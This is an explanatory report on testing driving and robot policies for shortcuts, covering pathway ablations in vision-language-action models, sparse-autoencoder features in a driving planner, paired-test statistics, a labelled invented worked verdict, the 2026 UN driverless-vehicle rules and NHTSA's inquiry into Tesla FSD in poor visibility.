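Blocking the direct route from text to action made almost no difference on Goal, Spatial and Object. A policy can't do the Goal tasks without the instruction, so the instruction must have reached the action through the image tokens. When images and text could not exchange information, success on Goal fell to about the level of random guessing.

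Internal cuts need to be combined with scenes in which the cues conflict. In a familiar scene, the target's remembered place and its visible position are the same, so either pathway can bring the arm there. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the direct pathway had almost no effect in familiar scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. In a repeat with 250 runs, it reached the object 213 times with only the visual pathway cut. Once the target moves, the pathways lead to different places, and the direct one causes many of the failures. An evaluator who saw only the Object result might wrongly conclude that the direct pathway has little effect on where the arm goes.

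The results for the Long suite show how blocking a connection can mislead by pushing a network outside its normal range. When the researchers blocked the exchange between images and text, success fell to zero. When they also blocked the route from text to action, success rose to 71.5 per cent, although this removed more information. The arm could evidently do many of these tasks without the exchange. A likely explanation is that text tokens cut off from the images contained unfamiliar values, which disrupted the action until the researchers blocked those tokens too.

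The fall to 39.0 per cent on Long is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the blocked text included a start marker and a line break as well as the instruction. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the instruction's words, average success across the four suites fell by 1.3 points, compared with about 14 points when they blocked all the text. Most of the fall on Long therefore seems to have come from losing two tokens that don't describe the task.

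OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every run when its action tokens could not draw on the text, but still succeeded in 44 per cent of Spatial runs when they could not draw directly on the image. Its text tokens come after the image tokens and take in information from them, so the apparent language pathway can also carry visual information. Shi and colleagues describe their cuts as tests of whether a pathway is necessary under a particular intervention, and caution against equating the resulting failures with those that occur naturally in unfamiliar scenes.

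### Sparse features in a driving planner

Cutting a pathway removes many signals at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* tries to isolate individual signals in a small driving planner. The planner receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route command. All this information passes through a single list of 384 numbers, $x$, before the planner proposes 50 paths and chooses one.

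Individual numbers in such a list often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the list using a small number of active features:

1. An encoder converts $x$ into 384 feature values and sets all but the 24 largest to zero. Any negative values that remain also become zero.
2. A decoder tries to reconstruct $x$ from the remaining values.
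3. Training reduces the reconstruction error. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent a pattern that recurs across scenes.

Nobody specifies in advance what a feature should mean, but the researchers found four groups of features that tended to be active together, corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. These groups predicted the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy. However, the planner receives the command and the car's motion as inputs, so these results are not evidence that it uses the camera.

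To measure the camera's contribution, the researchers combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two motion histories. The command and motion history alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14 per cent on its own and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. The features therefore encode visual information, but these percentages don't measure how much that information affects the plan.

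The researchers then used an image editor to change 615 scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, while keeping the motion history and command the same. In one scene, changing the light to red strongly shifted a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Some edits also made unintended changes. In one image, the editor added a stop sign but deleted some parked cars, so the researchers could not attribute a feature's response to the sign alone.

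Finally, they tested whether changing a feature changes the plan by raising one feature at a time and letting the planner calculate a new path. Raising feature 137, which had the strongest effect on braking, increased planned braking in all 64 scenes tested.

The link between a feature's response to an edit and its effect on braking was much weaker. For the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the directions of the two matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. A feature that becomes more active when a light turns red is therefore only slightly more likely than not to make the car brake.

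Features are easy to misname. Feature 137 belongs to the group for fast straight driving, so someone might call it a "fast driving" feature, but raising it makes the planner brake. Features for bends were even more misleading, since those that were more active when the planned path curved sharply tended, if anything, to make the path straighter when the researchers raised them. The researchers suggest that their measure of curvature is numerically sensitive, which may explain part of this.

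A more direct test would use a pair of images in which only the traffic light differs. The evaluator would run the planner on the red-light image, but set one feature to its value from the green-light image. If the planner then drove on, its decision to stop must have depended on that feature. Repeating the test with equally large changes in random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. The evaluator would also need a closed-loop test, because the study used only open-loop ones.

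### Access to the weights

All these methods require access to the network's internal activity, and interventions also require the ability to change it. Zhang and colleagues had this access because the weights for all six policies had been released. A regulator or customer testing a commercial car would usually need the developer's cooperation.

The findings also apply only to the network examined. π0 and π0.5 were built on the same vision-language model and trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but their internal pathways have different effects. An evaluator would therefore need to repeat the tests after a developer retrains a policy. An evaluator without access to the weights can still move the target and change the request, which was enough to distinguish the scene shortcut from the instruction shortcut in all six policies.

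## From test results to a verdict

An evaluator should run the cheapest tests first, because an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary. If a policy ignores stopped vehicles in fifty recorded scenes, nobody needs a simulator to reject the claim that it brakes for them. A pass is worth less, since it rules out only the shortcuts that the test could detect. A sensible order is:

1. Blind baselines. These need only the benchmark and some training runs without sensors. If a blind policy scores nearly as well as the full system, the evaluator should stop citing the score and look for scenes in which blind policies fail. The full system goes on to the next test either way, because a weak benchmark is no evidence against it.
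2. Edited recordings. These need the finished policy, an image editor and between a few dozen and a few hundred frames. If the plans stay the same when a hazard in the car's path disappears, the developer should go back to training, after a few closed-loop runs to check that the policy doesn't simply brake a moment later. If the plans change in the right direction, testing goes on.
3. Cue conflicts. Someone has to build these scenes, but each needs only a few seconds of driving. Testing can stop if the policy follows a cue that will sometimes fail on the intended roads.
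4. Paired closed-loop routes. Fail2Drive's 200 routes with three random seeds come to 600 drives for each policy. A policy that passes here has earned a claim limited to the conditions tested.
5. Internal signals. These need the network's weights and are mainly useful after a failure, when the developer has to know whether the policy lacks the information or has it and follows another cue.

### Pairs, scenes and seeds

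Street scenes differ from each other far more than they differ from their own edited versions. Suppose a policy's braking varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², both with and without a pedestrian, and the two values for the same scene have a correlation of 0.95. The standard deviation of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 - 2 \times 0.95} = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32.$$

If the evaluator compared scenes that have pedestrians with unrelated scenes that don't, the corresponding figure would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The number of scenes needed for a given precision grows with the square of this figure, so the paired test needs only a twentieth as many.

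With yes-or-no outcomes such as collisions, only the pairs whose outcome changed are informative. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the study that introduced the Check-Up, seeing the pedestrian turned a collision into a clean pass 9 times for DiffusionDrive and did the reverse 5 times. If each of those 14 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42 per cent of the time. For SimLingo the counts were 21 and 30, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

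Frames from the same scene are not independent, because they show the same street, the same person and the same light. If each scene supplies $m$ frames whose results have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ frames are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With ten frames from each of 20 scenes and a correlation of 0.5, 200 frames are worth about 36. The evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole scenes: draw 20 scenes at random from the 20, with repeats allowed, average the paired differences, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the averages is a confidence interval clustered by scene.

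Repeated speeds and seeds need the same treatment. The 787 cases in which the Check-Up's policies needed to avoid a pedestrian came from at most 246 scenes, each run at three speeds on six policies, so they amount to far fewer than 787 independent observations. In closed loop, the evaluator should first average the seeds for each route pair, so that a hundred pairs with three seeds each count as a hundred observations.

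### How many frames each question needs

The Check-Up researchers also estimated how much data their measures require. They took the 170 nuScenes frames that all six policies shared, drew $n$ of them at random 400 times, and recorded how much each measure varied between draws. They then fitted

$$\text{sd}(n) = a\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{170}}.$$

The spread falls to zero at 170 because every draw then contains the same frames. For new frames it would be about $a/\sqrt{n}$. If a measure lies a distance $\delta$ from the threshold that matters, a 95 per cent interval will therefore exclude the threshold at roughly

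$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,a}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Halving the distance quadruples the number of frames. This explains most of what the researchers found:

- 14 frames settled, for every policy, that the night-style edit moved the plan more than removing the pedestrian did.
- 51 frames settled that planned distance differed from a human driver's, for the four policies that were far from the human figure. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 plan about as far as a human, so they would need hundreds or thousands of frames.
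- 10 frames were usually enough to rank the policies by planned distance, and 40 to rank them by how steady their plans stayed when the pedestrian required no reaction.
- Hazard sensitivity, the benefit of seeing the pedestrian, needed between 57 and 1,326 frames to distinguish from zero. This range leaves out SimLingo, whose estimate was practically zero already.

The last range is rough because the curve fitted poorly and, for four of the policies, the researchers had to extrapolate beyond their 170 frames. But the order of magnitude makes sense, because the benefit was tiny and only frames that call for a reaction contribute to it. Unfortunately, the question that matters most for safety takes hundreds of frames to answer, while the lighting result, which takes only 14, comes from the weakest measure.

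All these counts may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers drew single frames rather than whole scenes, and they estimated that the few dozen frames amount to only 3 to 13 recorded scenes. With the number of frames the formula above gives, an evaluator has only about an even chance of a clear result, and an 80 per cent chance requires about twice as many.

### Thresholds, and results that show no difference

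The evaluator should write down the thresholds before running the tests, since almost any result can look like a pass if the pass mark is chosen afterwards. For example, the Check-Up predicted that the hazard sensitivity of DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 in Singapore would be below 0.15. The estimates were only 0.09 and 0.11, but the prediction counted as failed because 148 frames were too few to rule out values above the limit. Without the written prediction, the researchers could have reported the low estimates as a success.

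Failing to detect a difference is also not evidence that there is none. Suppose that removing a vehicle from 30 scenes changes a policy's braking by 0.1 m/s² on average, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8. The policy might ignore the vehicle or brake for it quite firmly. To claim that it ignores the vehicle, the evaluator has to choose the smallest response that would matter, say 0.5 m/s², and collect enough scenes for the whole interval to fit between −0.5 and 0.5.

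Small counts need the same caution. A policy with no collisions in 30 independent runs could still have a true collision rate of nearly 10 per cent. Even if the Check-Up's 53 cases at the recorded speeds were independent, its single genuine avoidance is consistent with any true avoidance rate between almost zero and 10 per cent.

### A complete verdict on an invented policy

The policy and all the results in this example are invented. A developer claims that in daylight, on dry roads, at 5 to 20 metres per second, its camera-based policy brakes according to how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing. The rival cues are the other vehicle's brake lamps, the car's own speed and the location. The simulator rebuilds real streets from recordings. In tests with a fixed closing speed, the car travels at 15 metres per second and starts 30 metres behind the other vehicle.

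The policy passes a test if the whole 95 per cent interval meets the requirement, and fails if the whole interval misses it. Otherwise, the result is unresolved. A route counts as a collision if the policy crashes with at least two of three seeds.

| Test | Result (95% interval) | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score against a blind baseline | 88 against 85 | Gap of at least 20 | Benchmark uninformative |
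| Vehicle ahead removed, 120 recorded scenes | Brakes 1.4 m/s² harder with the vehicle (1.1 to 1.7) | More than 0.5 | Pass |
| Parked car repainted, 120 recorded scenes | Braking changes by 0.05 m/s² (−0.05 to 0.15) | Within ±0.3 | Pass |
| Closing at 10 m/s instead of 0, lamps off | Brakes 0.9 m/s² harder (0.6 to 1.2) | More than 0.3 | Pass |
| Closing at 10 m/s, lamps off | Brakes at 1.0 m/s² (0.7 to 1.3) | At least 1.7 | Fail |
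| Vehicle ahead brakes, lamps disabled or working, 60 route pairs | 15 collisions against 3, or 20 points more (9 to 31) | Less than 5 points more | Fail |
| New town or familiar town, 60 routes each | 4 collisions against 3, or 2 points more (−7 to 10) | Less than 5 points more | Unresolved |
| Fog or clear air, empty road | 0.2 m/s slower in fog (−0.1 to 0.5) | At least 2 m/s slower | Fail |

The policy brakes much harder when the vehicle ahead is in the recorded image than when it has been removed, but it brakes too gently in the simulator when the vehicle's lamps are off. These results seem inconsistent, probably because removing a vehicle also removes its lamps. In the 90 of 120 recorded scenes where the lamps were lit, the policy braked 1.7 m/s² harder with the vehicle present. In the other 30, it braked only 0.5 m/s² harder. The evaluator split the scenes this way after seeing the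 results, and vehicles with lit lamps were probably slowing more, so the split can only suggest an explanation. The simulator tests are better evidence because the closing speed was fixed and the requirement was written in advance.

The route pairs are consistent with them. The policy collided on 13 routes only when the lamps were disabled, and on one route only when they worked.

Three explanations remain for the weak braking with the lamps off. The policy may brake mainly for lamps and only slightly for the closing gap. It may instead respond to the distance itself, since a gap closing at 10 metres per second shrinks from 30 metres to about 20 within the first second. To check this, the evaluator could start the vehicle 20 metres ahead at the same speed as the car and see whether the policy brakes just as hard. Or the policy may detect unlit vehicles late. If so, a bright panel on the back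 of the vehicle should strengthen the braking as much as lit lamps do.

The evidence supports the claim that, in simulated daylight on dry roads, the policy depends heavily on brake lamps. It also supports the claim that, in those conditions, the policy brakes when the vehicle ahead gets closer, even if that vehicle's lamps are dark, but too weakly to avoid collisions reliably. The recorded scenes show that the policy responds to real vehicles, but not which of their features it responds to. The evaluator cannot say that the policy measures closing speed, as the developer claimed, or that it drives equally well in new towns. Settling the question about new towns would take about 380 routes in each town if the collision rates stayed the same.

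Fog isn't among the conditions the developer named, so the last row doesn't count against the claim, but something else has to keep the car out of fog. The developer already has enough evidence to keep the policy off public roads. Inspecting the network now would only help in choosing a remedy.

### Errors of judgement

Evaluators sometimes pass a slow policy because they mistake it for a perceptive one. The sign of a slow policy is a low collision rate that hardly changes when the hazard is removed, combined with much less progress than a human driver makes. DiffusionDrive and LTF both show this pattern in the Check-Up, which therefore advises repeating the hazard tests after any training that lengthens either policy's plans.

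Evaluators can also easily mistake a failure to recognise an unfamiliar object for a shortcut. A policy that can't recognise an object fails wherever the object is, whereas a policy with a shortcut fails when familiar objects appear in an unusual combination, such as cones without their warning sign. Evaluators can't tell the two apart unless they test both new objects in usual places and familiar objects in new places.

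Sometimes the benchmark is at fault. In a comparison by Löwens and colleagues on NAVSIM v1, their blind policy MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1, while PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives privileged information instead of camera images, scored 89.1. The lower score does not show that PDM-Closed had less information about the traffic. NAVSIM v2 scores can mislead in a similar way. In the Check-Up's 783 Singapore scenes, rules about where the car may drive accounted for 95 per cent of the spread between policies, so a low rank there is little evidence of how a policy responds to pedestrians. An evaluator should suspect the scoring when human drivers, or planners with better information, lose points in the same scenes.

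A public test can also end up in the training data. On the Check-Up's nuScenes frames, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 had the smallest errors against the human path, at 0.68 and 0.77 metres, while the other four models ranged from 0.88 to 3.28. They are the only two of the six whose training included nuScenes data or material derived from it. They may be better models, but that training would produce the same ranking. Testing all six on new scenes made by the same method would show whether the advantage remains, so whoever runs a public benchmark should keep some of its pairs unpublished.

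### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after sale and equip them to record safety-relevant data. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria".

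The proposal also requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and document a safety case, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

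This approach largely leaves the search for shortcuts to the manufacturer and its assessors. If a safety case claims that the car brakes for vehicles ahead, an assessor could ask for results with those vehicles' brake lamps disabled. But a manufacturer that never ran such a test could still offer a long record of good driving in ordinary traffic, where brake lamps light up as the gap closes, so the record wouldn't show which of the two the car responds to.

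The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Korea Herald, explains that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approved vehicles, while the 1998 agreement, under which the United States, Canada and China voted, has no mutual recognition. An official of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM reports that they will do so about one month after adoption, but the two dates may refer to different agreements.

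China has also drafted a mandatory national standard, which was going through approval in June 2026. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the standard sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation, introduces standardised test scenarios and includes measures to keep drivers from trusting the automation too much. Manufacturers can also follow industry standards, including ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 on evaluating autonomous products.

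### An investigation of driving in glare and fog

The UN rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, in which a person must stay ready to take over. One such system is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which relies on cameras alone. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA sought to assess whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately, and whether similar crashes had occurred.

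NHTSA closed this stage on 18 March 2026 by publishing its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

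This is an example of the missing-information case in the criteria for genuine use. The system allegedly fails to detect when its cameras' view is impaired and to warn the driver. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it gave Tesla until 12 August to supply, among other things:

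- the distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time between an obstruction to visibility coming into view, the system recognising it, and any warning to the driver;
- counts of correct, missed and false detections for the software that recognises poor visibility, and how many of its training examples show fog, glare or dust;
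- any changes made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and their side effects.

The accuracy of relative speed estimates in fog shows whether the system could have information about how fast a gap is closing, but not whether it brakes accordingly. The last request matters because a system tuned to reduce unnecessary braking may also miss more real hazards.

The letter is the latest known official step. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the inquiry as ongoing.

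### What a crash can show

The same article describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. Just before midnight, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or established that poor visibility played any part.

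If the logs confirm that the system was on, it may have failed to detect the patrol car, or it may have detected the car and still planned to drive on, as TF++ did at a simulated roadblock. Investigators could use logs and video to determine which happened. They could not determine which cue would have made the system stop, because there is no matching run of the crash with one thing changed.

Nine crashes also don't give a failure rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but mileage doesn't show how often FSD handled glare well. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The public has even less information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points to redactions in the federal records of crashes like these.

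A crash can still refute a broad claim. NHTSA asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". One confirmed crash in which the software failed to recognise glare would count heavily against that claim, even without statistics.

A developer can learn more by running a paired test on the crash. If the car saved its sensor data, engineers can run the same software version on the recording, once unchanged and once with the glare or the emergency lights edited out, and compare the plans. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a similar comparison that changes the software instead of the scene, to assess whether a newer way of processing camera data would have improved detection in each crash. Either comparison is valid only until the new plan would have made the car move differently, because the recording can't show what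 its cameras would have captured after that.
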